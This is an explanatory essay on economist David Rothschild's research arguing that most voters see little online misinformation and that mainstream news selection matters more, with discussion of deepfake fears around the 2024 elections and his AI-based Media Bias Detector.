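# David Rothschild on generative AI, misinformation and the 2024 elections

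## Who David Rothschild is and what he has said about AI and elections

David Rothschild is an economist at Microsoft Research in New York who studies polling, prediction markets and how people get their news. Contrary to most public commentary on misinformation, he argues that most people see very little false content online, that the few who see a lot of it mostly seek it out, and that mainstream news (established newspapers, broadcasters and their websites) does more to shape what voters believe. He and his co-authors developed most of this argument before generative AI became a consumer product. Many people expected AI-made fakes to mislead voters on a large scale in 2024, a year with many elections. Rothschild's argument gives a reason to doubt that they would, but he has said very little about this himself.

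Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made with AI, of something that did not happen. The word comes from a Reddit user's screen name in 2017, according to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. A cheap fake misleads without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage. Misinformation is a wider term for false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. A deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe is misinformation, and so is a politician's false claim about mail ballots when a newspaper repeats it without correction. Rothschild has spent far more time on newspapers than on deepfakes or cheap fakes.

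### From election forecasts to the news

Rothschild studied civil engineering and history at Brown University. After graduating in 2002, he handled rally merchandise for the Democrats' campaign in Texas. According to his *CV*, he then ran DemStore, a political merchandise company that served all the major Democratic presidential campaigns in 2004. This partisan background is relevant because two of his regular examples of poor news judgement are the press's attention to Hillary Clinton's emails in 2016 and to Joe Biden's age in 2024.

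Rothschild did his doctorate in applied economics at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, from 2006 to 2011. He had never taken an economics class as an undergraduate. In *Econ3* (2021), an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast, he traced his interest in news to the Iraq war. He said he knew no one who thought the war was a good idea, the media did not reflect that, and he wanted to understand what kind of economy produced such coverage.

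Rothschild first became known as a forecaster. In 2010 he founded PredictWise, a forecasting site that drew on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet can serve as a probability. Advertising Week's *David Rothschild*, a speaker's biography and so not a neutral source, credits him with correctly calling 50 of the 51 Electoral College contests in February 2012, nine months before the vote. He joined Microsoft that year after working at Yahoo. He also worked on polls that rely on volunteers instead of random samples, and he doubted that polls were as precise as pollsters claimed. *Popular Writing*, the list of articles on his website, includes a 2016 New York Times piece in which he told readers to treat a 3-point margin of error as 7 points.

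News became a main subject of Rothschild's research after the 2016 election. He recalled on the Microsoft podcast that people at conferences in early 2017 debated remedies for fake news, such as news literacy lessons or bans on certain actors, when nobody had established how much news Americans consumed or how much of it was fake. He started Project Ratio to find out, with the economist Markus Mobius and Duncan Watts, then a colleague at Microsoft and now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The project tracked what news outlets put out, what people watched and clicked on, and what he called absorption, which the team measured by surveying people about what they knew. Since 2021 he has also led research at Penn, where his team built the Media Bias Detector, a tool that uses AI to classify what major publishers cover.

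### What people feared before the 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in the election cycle of 2023 and 2024, according to *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's annual survey of global risks ranked misinformation and disinformation (false content spread on purpose) first among the risks of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war between states. Some forecasts were specific to AI. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in a December 2023 report carried by Fortune that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" and imagined fake footage of Biden being rushed to hospital days before the vote. He added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In April 2024 Julius van de Laar, a strategist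 who had worked for Barack Obama's campaign, told a conference that the presidential race would come down to a few votes in a few counties, "so AI might just make the difference" (Fortune, 2024). By October the Atlantic Council (2024) wrote of "boundless speculation" about AI threats to the election.

### What Rothschild said, in date order

Rothschild came closest to making a prediction about fakery before any of this, during the row over mail ballots in Donald Trump's first term. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that as technology and propaganda evolve, people spread misinformation in subtler ways, and the overt fake news that everyone was chasing "becomes less important". The article's example of overt fakery is a made-up story that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and its example of the subtler kind is a news outlet quoting Trump's baseless claims of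 ballot fraud. Rothschild did not address where a good deepfake belongs on that scale, and it is hard to place, since the event is as invented as the pope's endorsement but the evidence looks real.

In June 2021 Hunt Allcott, the host of the Microsoft podcast, asked Rothschild whether the news would get better or worse over the next decade. Rothschild most feared the popularity of low-quality first-person commentary, especially on video. He did not mention AI or deepfakes. That October he gave a talk that NULab, a research centre at Northeastern University, posted under the title "Mainstream Media is the Problem".

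Five days before that talk, he and four co-authors had sent *Nature* the manuscript of what became his best-known statement on the subject. It appeared on 5 June 2024, five months before the US presidential election. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues from a review of existing research that most people see little false content, and that exposure is high only in a small fringe that wants such material. The article does not discuss generative AI. It mentions deepfakes in one sentence, which cites a study that had found 31 deepfake videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views. Just before that, it cites a news report that a deceptively edited video of Biden, apparently a cheap fake, had drawn more than 17 million views across several platforms. Both figures illustrate that a view count sounds alarming until one compares it with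 everything else people watch. The article does not address whether deepfakes persuade the people who see them, or whether better tools would produce many more.

The timing partly explains this omission. October 2021 was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the authors also limited their review to false and inflammatory content on social media. But they kept adding new research, some of it from 2023 and 2024, before *Nature* accepted the article in April 2024, so they had time to discuss AI if they had thought it affected their conclusions. They may have thought it did not, or that there was too little research to review, but nothing in the article indicates which.

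A month later, on 6 July 2024, Rothschild discussed generative AI in public on Wharton Business Radio's *Behind the Markets Podcast*, an investment programme. The episode was called "Misconceptions on misinformation" and, judging by the programme's published summary, mostly covered the same ground as the *Nature* article. According to the summary, he and the host also discussed AI's possible effects "on society and productivity", and Rothschild saw both opportunities and challenges in generative AI. The summary doesn't list the challenges. They might have included fake videos of candidates, but given the mention of productivity and the audience of investors, the discussion was probably at least as much about work and the economy. The episode is therefore not reliable evidence of his views on deepfakes.

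AI has a different role in *How choice can skew the public's understanding of what is real*, an It's All Journalism podcast episode of 15 July 2024, where it is the tool behind the Media Bias Detector. In the episode, Rothschild worries about human editors, who publish mostly correct material but can still leave readers misinformed through their choice of topics and framing. He used the attempt on Trump's life two days earlier as an example, saying that there was no "ground truth" about how the press should have told that story.

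Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, the interview with Rothschild published closest to the 2024 presidential election, does not mention AI. It came out on 24 October, twelve days before the vote, when deepfakes had been in the headlines for most of a year, but neither he nor the interviewer raised them in the conversation as Undark edited it. The interviewer did cite a comment in *Nature* that defended concern about misinformation in the coming election, and Rothschild answered that the two sides were talking past each other. He also made two remarks about new technology in general, the first of which could be used to argue for calm about deepfakes and the second for caution. He said that people have long blamed society's ills on new media, and listed the internet, television, radio, music and books. He also said that short videos on TikTok and its imitators are a very different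 experience from the news feeds of a few years earlier, and that researchers will have to keep monitoring such changes. He added that neither he nor his co-authors want to hold to a position "despite new evidence".

*Popular Writing* lists twelve articles and interviews from June 2024 to May 2025. None of their titles mentions AI or deepfakes, and their subjects include the debates, Biden's age, tariffs and Trump's first hundred days. According to a note on the same page, his output from 2017 to 2023 was "mainly lost to Twitter", and he moved to Threads in 2024 and to Bluesky from 2025. His social media posts could well include remarks about particular deepfakes, but none has come to wider notice. There is also no known article, interview or talk in which Rothschild says what he thinks deepfakes did, or would do, to the 2024 elections. Anyone who presents him as having dismissed the danger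 is extending his argument about misinformation to a case he is not known to have discussed.

He has since written at length about generative AI's effect on the economy. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) argue that its larger economic effect will come from making it easier for consumers and businesses to communicate, through AI agents that deal with each other on their behalf. They describe news as a product that such agents could repackage so that a reader gets only the parts of a story that are new to her. They do not mention elections or false content.

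### The Microsoft question

David Rothschild, an economist who works for a technology company, says that people worry too much about social media. The obvious objection is that he has a conflict of interest. One listener who reviewed the *Behind the Markets* episode compared him to a Philip Morris researcher playing down the dangers of smoking. Undark raised the objection more politely, asking how he would reassure readers who suspected an effort to protect the industry's profitable products.

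Rothschild pointed to his four co-authors, all of them academics. He described the review process, which lasted from October 2021 to April 2024, as intense. He and his co-authors went through the text line by line to check that the literature supported each claim. He also said that Microsoft Research does not review its researchers' publications before they come out, a policy he traced to the model of Bell Labs, the telephone company's old research laboratory. He thought the topic was fairly remote from Microsoft's business.

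The point about peer review is the strongest of these, because the reviewers whom *Nature* names, Stephan Lewandowsky, David Rand and Emma Spiro, research misinformation and are well placed to spot a slanted reading of the evidence. The point about academic co-authors is weaker. The article's disclosure statement declares no competing interests but lists a connection to a technology company for each of the five. Ceren Budak and Watts used to work for Microsoft Research, and Watts has received money from Google. Brendan Nyhan has received grants from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and both he and Emily Thorson took part, as independent academics, in a large study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election. Such connections are common in this field, partly because the companies hold the data. They do not show that anyone distorted a result, and Budak and colleagues ask for things that platforms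 have resisted, such as more data for outside researchers and accountability for the extreme content that reaches the fringe.

The absence of company review rules out censorship, but an employer can still subtly influence which questions seem worth asking. The remoteness Rothschild claimed also depends on the topic. Microsoft is a minor player in social media but a major seller of generative AI. If he were to argue that AI-made fakes pose little danger to elections, he would be talking about his employer's business, and readers would have more reason to ask him Undark's question again.

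## Why he thinks most voters see little false content

Rothschild's argument rests on published measurements of what people watch and read, so readers can check it without having to trust Microsoft. In the 2024 *Nature* article, Budak and colleagues used these measurements to dispute three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false or extreme content, that platforms' algorithms are the main reason, and that social media is a major cause of wider problems such as political polarization. Much of the evidence is their own, as at least one of the five authors worked on the main study of Americans' media diets and on each of the three YouTube studies they rely on most. The data run from 2016 to early 2023 and are mostly from 2020 or before, so most of the evidence predates the wide use of generative AI.

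### Four ways to overstate exposure

Exposure is how much of a kind of content people see, as distinct from how much exists or how much they share. Budak and colleagues think public debate exaggerates exposure in four ways.

Commentators often quote a large number of views without giving the total for the platform. In 2017 Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as ordinary Americans online, had reached as many as 126 million people in the United States before the 2016 election. The press repeated that number widely but paid much less attention to the estimate that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

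The significance of an hour of false content also depends on how much other media a person consumes. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated Americans' total media consumption from January 2016 to December 2018. They combined a television panel of about 100,000 people with panels that recorded computer and phone use. They counted as fake news all time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had labelled deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan, a list broad enough to include Breitbart. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, about 400 of them on content unrelated to news. Fake news took up 0.15% of the total, or roughly 40 seconds a day, and about 1% of the time people spent on news. Rothschild, a co-author, had this sort of result in mind when he told Microsoft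 Research's podcast in 2021 that fake news was "not a major problem", since people consumed little of it.

Forty seconds is an average, and a few heavy users push it up. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Twitter around the 2016 election in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, found exposure even more concentrated when they tracked the web browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist YouTube channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time participants spent on such channels. That 0.6% is about seven people, so the figure is imprecise. (The *Nature* article has 6.3% of users accounting for 79.8% of exposure, which may confuse everyone who watched any of these videos with the few who watched most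 of them.) The typical person therefore sees less false or extreme content than the average suggests.

Engagement, meaning public reactions such as likes, shares and comments, is a poor measure of exposure. Researchers and journalists use it because platforms make it easier to find. But people share things partly to impress an audience, and they read much that they never share. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Rothschild had described the same gap by 2021, saying that hard-right publications filled the daily lists of most-shared links on Facebook, while most of the news people read there was mainstream.

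These errors may help explain why Americans, according to a survey that Budak and colleagues cite, think 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

### What 17 million views amounts to

The 17 million views of the edited 2020 video of Joe Biden would be a very small share of all views on Facebook. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US had 776.3 million views between them, which was 0.04% of all content views on the platform in the country. That implies a total of about 1.9 trillion views in three months. A fake with 17 million views would account for about 9 in every million, or between 8 and 10 because the 0.04% is rounded. The Biden video's actual share would be much lower, because only hundreds of thousands of its views were on Facebook.

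Nine in a million is the fake's share of views, though, and the share of voters who saw it could be much larger. The Census Bureau put the US adult population at about 245 million in 2016. If nobody watched the fake twice, 17 million views would mean that 7% of adults had seen it.

Neither number measures persuasion. Budak and colleagues argue that media effects usually need repetition and fade quickly, so seeing one fake once is unlikely to do much. But if the fake reached 17 million different people and changed one vote in a thousand, it would change 17,000 votes. That would be a tiny share of the national total, but it might decide a close state if the viewers were concentrated there. The campaign strategist Julius van de Laar was worried about that kind of race. Similarly, a fake aimed at the speakers of one minority language would add very little to Facebook's total, even if it fooled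 most of them.

### Demand and algorithms

Rothschild said that personal preferences, not algorithms, lead people to false and radical content, and that the people who see it are the ones who look for it (Reissman, 2024, *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*). He told Undark that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

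His own evidence for this comes from Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. He and his co-authors studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They reasoned that if YouTube's recommendations pulled people towards extremes, far-right videos would be more common late in a session and in longer sessions. They found no such trend. People reached 41% of far-right videos from a page outside YouTube and 36% from another video on the site. Viewers in the far-right group were about three times as likely as the average user to read far-right websites. The method's weakness is that browsing records show what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them. The far right's share of viewing time did rise, from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

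Chen and colleagues could see the recommendations because their browser extension saved a copy of each YouTube page. They defined falling into a "rabbit hole" as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one being watched, while not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to only 3% of participants. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of views of such channels. Attitudes from a 2018 survey also predicted viewing in 2020. The researchers' model predicted that people with the lowest score for hostility to women would spend less than half a minute a week on "alternative" channels, a milder category than extremist ones, and that those with the highest score would spend more than six hours.

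YouTube may have created some of this demand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendation system it used before changes in 2019 may have introduced people to the channels they later subscribed to. No study of 2020 can rule that out.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's own choices. The researchers took real people's viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022 and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube would treat the accounts alike. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always clicking on the top recommendation. On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's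 recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. This is good evidence that the algorithm was not pushing such people toward more partisan videos. But the researchers scored videos for partisanship, not accuracy, and a moderate channel can carry a false story.

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) read the YouTube research differently. In *Systematic review*, they found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommendation system in leading people to it. In one of the seven, users could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones within two clicks. That is a fair reason for concern about YouTube's design, but it doesn't tell us how many people make those two clicks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that few do. Recommended videos may also become more extreme only gradually.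 In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, automated accounts with very right-wing histories followed a trail of recommendations, and the average slant of the videos moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

An experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election provided a more direct test. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of one ranked by the algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more untrustworthy content. The algorithm had been keeping some of it from them, although on Facebook it had also shown them more from sources that shared their politics. After three months without it, their political attitudes had not measurably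 changed.

An experiment like this can't detect everything an algorithm does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, published in 2025, points out that ranking may also change what people choose to post, which affects everyone, including users whose feed is chronological. The same researchers found that tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm left users feeling worse about their political opponents than tweets in chronological order did. Rothschild's claim that algorithms rarely push ordinary people to extremes is well supported, but the stronger claim that they merely reflect demand is harder to defend.

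### Correlation and cause

Social media use and political polarization have both risen over the past two decades, but Budak and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that one caused the other, because it leaves open what would have happened without the platforms. For example, the yellow vest protesters in France organised on Facebook, but the French have been holding street protests since the Revolution.

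Experiments on Facebook's effects have had mixed results. Americans who stopped using Facebook for a study became less polarized in their views on policy, but their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In Bosnia, people who stopped using it became less positive about members of other groups. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 election that cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

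*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the study that comes closest to measuring an effect on votes. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of users received 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between this exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes.

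The study's margin of error matters in a close race. Its central estimate was that the Russian posts had lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval that ran from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78, slightly more than the 0.77 points by which he won Wisconsin. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put the upper limit below 0.7, and they note that Clinton would have needed other states as well. Only about a fifth of adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller. Russian tweets are therefore very unlikely to have decided the election, but a survey of this size can't reliably detect effects as small as the margins that decide some states.

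The Russian case also does not fit well with Rothschild's view that people who see false content have looked for it. Most of the Russian posts reached people as retweets by ordinary accounts they already followed. A strong Republican may well have chosen friends who shared such posts, but that shows much weaker demand than subscribing to an extremist channel.

### Objections to the exposure data

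Most of these studies classify websites or channels, not individual stories. Allen and colleagues therefore missed false stories on sites outside their list and posts that did not link to a website, such as videos uploaded straight to Facebook, which is how many deepfakes spread. Lists can also overcount, because disreputable sites publish true stories too. Budak and colleagues accept both points but reply that different lists give consistently low numbers, such as 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, or between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the US, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that one list was badly drawn up, but a poor one to the worry that all the lists miss the same kind of content, and some of their colleagues have since found content that they miss. According to Penn Engineering Today, Allen,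 Watts and David Rand concluded that factual but misleading stories about Covid vaccines did more damage than the false posts that fact-checkers had flagged.

The studies also have limited data on phones. Allen and colleagues knew how long people spent in each app, but had to estimate how much news they saw there from the links that desktop users clicked. Chen and colleagues covered only two desktop browsers. In the data behind Rothschild's YouTube study, 40% of the mobile panel visited the site at least once a month, against 20% of the desktop panel. He and his co-authors cite research that people read more news on computers than on phones, which eases the concern somewhat, but they could not rule out that phone users watch more radical content. The growth of short videos on phones since then makes the lack of phone data more serious.

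A small share of a huge platform's users is still a lot of people. The same team estimates that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on YouTube in an average month between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues say that groups of this size deserve attention, but that it is a mistake to treat them as typical.

Rothschild and his co-authors concede that nearly all of their evidence comes from the US and Western Europe. They expect people elsewhere to see more false content, partly because platforms make less effort there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours on work against false or misleading content, only 13% of it outside the US. A year later it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. Rothschild therefore has good evidence that exposure is low among American voters, but very little about voters in countries such as India or Indonesia.

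The extremism researcher J. M. Berger (2024) had a broader complaint. He wrote the day after the *Nature* article appeared, partly in anger at a newsletter that had taken the article as a sign that the panic over misinformation might be over. He agreed that journalists sometimes distort the research, but he thought the authors had refuted only "three very specific claims", none of them universally accepted, and that readers were drawing a much larger conclusion. He pointed to the return of measles and to an estimate that 232,000 Americans may have died because they were reluctant to get a Covid vaccine.

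Those deaths show how much is at stake, but they don't establish how many were caused by online falsehoods, which Budak and colleagues consider unsettled. Berger's point about counting is stronger. Politicians and television producers use social media heavily, and when a presenter reads out a false post, nobody adds the television audience to the post's views. A tiny online audience is therefore less reassuring if it includes people who can repeat a falsehood to many others. Budak and colleagues agree that politicians and journalists carry viral falsehoods to far larger audiences, so the two sides disagree more about whether to call this a problem with social media than about how it happens.

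### Acting on the heaviest consumers

If exposure is as concentrated as these studies suggest, a campaign to warn the whole public about false content will mostly reach people who see hardly any. Rothschild told Undark that he wants to "fight it where the problems are". Budak and colleagues ask platforms and researchers to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers as well as the typical user. They would then hold companies to account for tools, such as subscriptions, groups and payments, that let producers of extreme material build an audience and earn money from it. Outside researchers would need far more data for this, and Budak and colleagues suggest secure facilities like those where approved researchers use confidential US census records. They also want companies and academics to run joint field experiments to find out which features do harm.

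Reducing demand would be harder. Budak and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how to change the hostile attitudes to women and minorities that go with watching extremist channels, but they don't say how. Rothschild told Undark that the existence of such demand was a question of human nature that he couldn't solve. Blocking the supply has limits too. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right, but its users moved to similar sites and their total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall.

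## Why he thinks mainstream news matters more

If most Americans see little false content online, their mistaken beliefs about politics must mostly come from somewhere else, and Rothschild points to mainstream news. He thinks newspapers and broadcasters repeat too many of politicians' false claims. He also argues, more unusually, that a series of accurate stories can leave people with a wrong idea of what is happening and what matters.

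### The New York Times in 2016

Watts and Rothschild (2017) made this argument in *Don't blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media*, an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. They thought the press was giving fake news and Russian trolls far more attention than their likely effect on the 2016 election deserved, and ignoring its own part in the result. To examine that part, they collected all 399 articles from the front page of the printed New York Times over the last 69 days of the campaign, and two researchers read each one. Of the 150 articles about the campaign, 80 covered the horse race (who was ahead, which party was squabbling), 54 covered scandals or personal conduct, and 16 covered policy. Only five compared the two candidates' policies.

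In six days, starting just after the FBI reopened its investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails, the Times ran ten front-page stories on the subject. Watts and Rothschild wrote that this matched the number of front-page stories it ran on all policy issues in the whole 69 days. By their own figures, that is true only if one leaves out six policy stories that gave no details of either candidate's plans. They also read only the text printed on the front page, so a story that gave those details on an inside page counted as having none. Still, the imbalance was about as large on the Times's website, where they found 291 articles on scandals and 70 on policy.

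Of the scandal stories on the Times's front pages, 29 were mainly about Trump and 25 about Clinton, so they do not show that the paper was harder on her. For evidence that the press was, Watts and Rothschild relied on researchers at Harvard and MIT, who had counted about 65,000 sentences on Clinton-related emails across many outlets, against 40,000 on all of Trump's scandals. The 65,000 include coverage of emails stolen from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman. US intelligence agencies blamed Russia for those thefts, so some of the coverage Watts and Rothschild criticize was also a success for foreign interference.

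Accurate news can mislead through selection, which is editors' choice of what subjects to cover and how often, and through framing, which is a story's angle, tone and emphasis. The Times's coverage of Obamacare, Barack Obama's health insurance law, had both problems. Only four front-page stories in the 69 days dealt with the law, and all four focused on trouble in the insurance market. One described Trump attacking Clinton over rising premiums but left out that, because of subsidies, 86% of people in the law's insurance marketplaces would not pay more. The story contained no factual errors, but a reader could conclude from it that nearly everyone's bill was going up.

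### From Project Ratio to *Nature*

Knowledge at Wharton reported that Rothschild drew on figures from Project Ratio, which found that Americans spent about five times as much time on television news as on online news. He and his co-authors concluded that public ignorance and polarization were more likely to come from ordinary news, or from avoiding the news altogether, than from overt fakery.

Some people avoid the news, which is a different problem from bad coverage and weakens the case against editors. Rothschild acknowledged the problem in the abstract of his 2021 talk, "Mainstream Media is the Problem", published by NULab, where he wrote that many key demographic groups consume almost no news. Better front pages would not reach them directly. His later answer is that they absorb whatever stays at the top of the news long enough. In *How the Media Bias Detector Shows Differences in Public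 Discourse*, Rothschild and Gardiner (2024) wrote that poorly informed swing voters probably hadn't watched either presidential debate that year, so what mattered was what reached them indirectly. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

Budak and colleagues make the claim more cautiously in their 2024 *Nature* article. They call the mainstream media "a key mechanism for exposing broad audiences to false claims", which often start with politicians. They give Covid-19 and voter fraud in the 2020 election as examples, and want to find ways to discourage the press from amplifying such claims. Researchers can test this charge of repeating falsehoods by checking the claims. The 2017 charge of poor emphasis is harder to test, and it is the one Rothschild has since tried hardest to measure.

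### How the Media Bias Detector works

Reading front pages by hand is slow. The Media Bias Detector, which Rothschild and his colleagues launched in June 2024, does similar work every day with a large language model, so he uses generative AI himself, to measure the news. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Media Bias Detector*, describe the process:

1. Five times a day, the software saves the homepages of major publishers. It began with the Associated Press, Breitbart, CNN, Fox News, the Guardian, HuffPost, the New York Times, USA Today, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The team added eleven more in May 2025.
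2. It ranks the articles on each homepage by position, headline size and pictures, and keeps the top 20 for analysis. It skips videos, podcasts and photo galleries.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o, or a smaller version of it, assigns each article one topic and one subtopic from a fixed list. It also scores tone and political lean, each from -5 to +5, and explains its scores. It scores headlines separately and labels every sentence as, for example, fact, opinion or quotation.
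4. The software groups each day's articles by event. It turns each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links the articles whose numbers are most alike.
5. People check about 150 topic labels a day and revise the list of topics when the news outgrows it.

In June 2025 the checkers accepted 86.5% of the topics and 83.1% of the subtopics. Three doctoral students reviewed lean and tone in 50 articles. They fully agreed with the model's analysis of lean 73% of the time and of tone 78% of the time, and mostly agreed "somewhat" with the rest. The grouping by event scored even higher, but the team tested it on only one day. These figures probably overstate the model's performance a little, because the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own. Haider and colleagues accept that risk, and they can't rule out that the model and the reviewers share a political bias.

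The Detector also leaves out television, the medium that Rothschild considers most important. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, which he co-wrote, found that as many as 17% of Americans got their television news almost entirely from one political side, compared with a few per cent online. "Mainstream news" therefore differs from one viewer to another. The label is also inconsistent across studies. Breitbart is one of the Detector's original ten mainstream publishers, but Rothschild's 2020 study of media diets counted it as fake news.

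### What it found in 2024

The ten publishers ran more than 8,000 articles on the presidential horse race in 2024, compared with about 3,000 on all policy topics combined. Many of the policy articles were Breitbart's coverage of immigration.

In *2024 Election Recap*, Gardiner and Rothschild listed the top story of each day from the Biden-Trump debate on 27 June to election day. Biden's poor performance in that debate was the top story for nine days, and the attempt on Trump's life for five. Biden's withdrawal, Kamala Harris's choice of running mate and her own debate with Trump led for three days each. An economic story led on only one day, 17 August, when Harris announced proposals on housing and taxes.

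That last figure is limited evidence of how much outlets covered the economy. The Detector groups similar articles from the same day into events, which works well for a shooting or a debate. But if outlets cover prices week after week, each from its own angle, they could publish a great deal about the economy without producing a top event.

Rothschild has most emphasized the comparison between coverage of Biden's age and coverage of Project 2025, a plan led by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for a second Trump term. In *New York Times: Biden’s age is 10.9x more important than Trump’s Project 2025*, Rothschild, Tohidi and Watts counted homepage articles from 1 January to 5 November 2024. The Project 2025 figures below for publishers other than the Times are calculated from the ratios they gave.

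| Publisher | Biden's age | Project 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 293 | 27 | 10.9 |
| Fox News | 341 | 7 | 48.7 |
| Breitbart | 381 | 11 | 34.6 |
| HuffPost | 204 | about 73 | 2.8 |
| The Guardian | 138 | about 39 | 3.5 |

The one-label rule probably makes these ratios too high. An article about Trump's deportation plans could be labeled immigration instead of Project 2025, even if it described a policy that was also in Project 2025. National Review's *Dammit — the Media Are Just Too Distracted by Biden’s Meltdown* (2024), a conservative response to complaints like Rothschild's, said that Project 2025 had received plenty of coverage and that the public doesn't usually follow 900-page think-tank documents.

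Rothschild's own test, which is to ask for the total, can fairly be applied here too. The Times had 14,777 articles on its homepage in that period, and 2% of them were about Biden's age. That is still far more than the share of Russian posts in Facebook feeds, and it amounts to almost one article a day. If repetition shapes beliefs more than a single exposure does, as Rothschild told Undark, a daily theme in a major newspaper matters more than a single viral fake, even one with millions of views.

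Trump's age received much less attention than Biden's, although he is only three years younger. Gardiner (2024), in *A comparison of media coverage on Trump's age vs. Biden's age*, counted 420 articles about Biden's age in the week after the June debate. After Trump's poor debate against Harris in September, there were too few articles about his age for the topic to appear among the Detector's events. The gap also appears outside the Detector's data. Media Matters' *Study* (2024), from a liberal watchdog that ran its own search of five leading newspapers, found nearly ten times as many articles on Biden's age or mental acuity as on Trump's.

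### How much coverage was too much

These counts cannot show how many articles would have been right. Rothschild, Watts and Wang (2024) concede in *Joe Biden's (but not Donald Trump's) age* that there is no "ground truth" for the right amount, so they compare one subject with another. Over nine days in February 2024, the Times ran 26 articles about Biden's age and 10 about Trump's threat to abandon NATO allies who had not paid enough. They also accused the Times of circular coverage, in which it reported heavily on Biden's age, asked voters about it in a poll, and then reported their concern as news. Coverage had stopped for almost two weeks before the poll restarted it.

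The timing supports them on the second burst of stories. But voters could also have worried about Biden's age because they had watched him speak, and the post complained that the articles identified few problems with his performance. A very large audience then saw such a problem live in the debate on 27 June, and Biden left the race 24 days later. Joseph Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, argued that the fitness of a man with control of nuclear weapons deserved close attention whether or not the coverage helped Trump. After that debate it is hard to disagree with him. The lack of interest in Trump's age is harder to defend. Good Politics/Bad Politics' *Does the difference in Trump and Biden age coverage come down to party politics?*, a commentary from Trump's second term, calls his signs of ageing "not subtle".

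The conclusion also depends on which topics are compared. Comparing coverage of Clinton's emails with that of policy, or coverage of Biden's age with that of NATO or Project 2025, suggests that the press helped Trump. But Rothschild reported in *David's Personal Highlights of the Media Bias Detector!* that Trump's legal troubles were among the most covered political subjects of early 2024. A Republican could compare those articles with the coverage of some neglected failing of Biden's and find bias in the other direction.

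Rothschild's posts are weakest on the media's motives. Gardiner and Rothschild wrote that the media slowed down twice, "once to drive Biden out of the race" and once for the attempt on Trump's life, and that this was what it "really wanted" people to hear. Counting articles cannot show what editors want. Fox News and the Guardian want very different things, yet both covered Biden's age heavily, most likely because a president struggling through a debate is big news.

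### Whether coverage changes beliefs or votes

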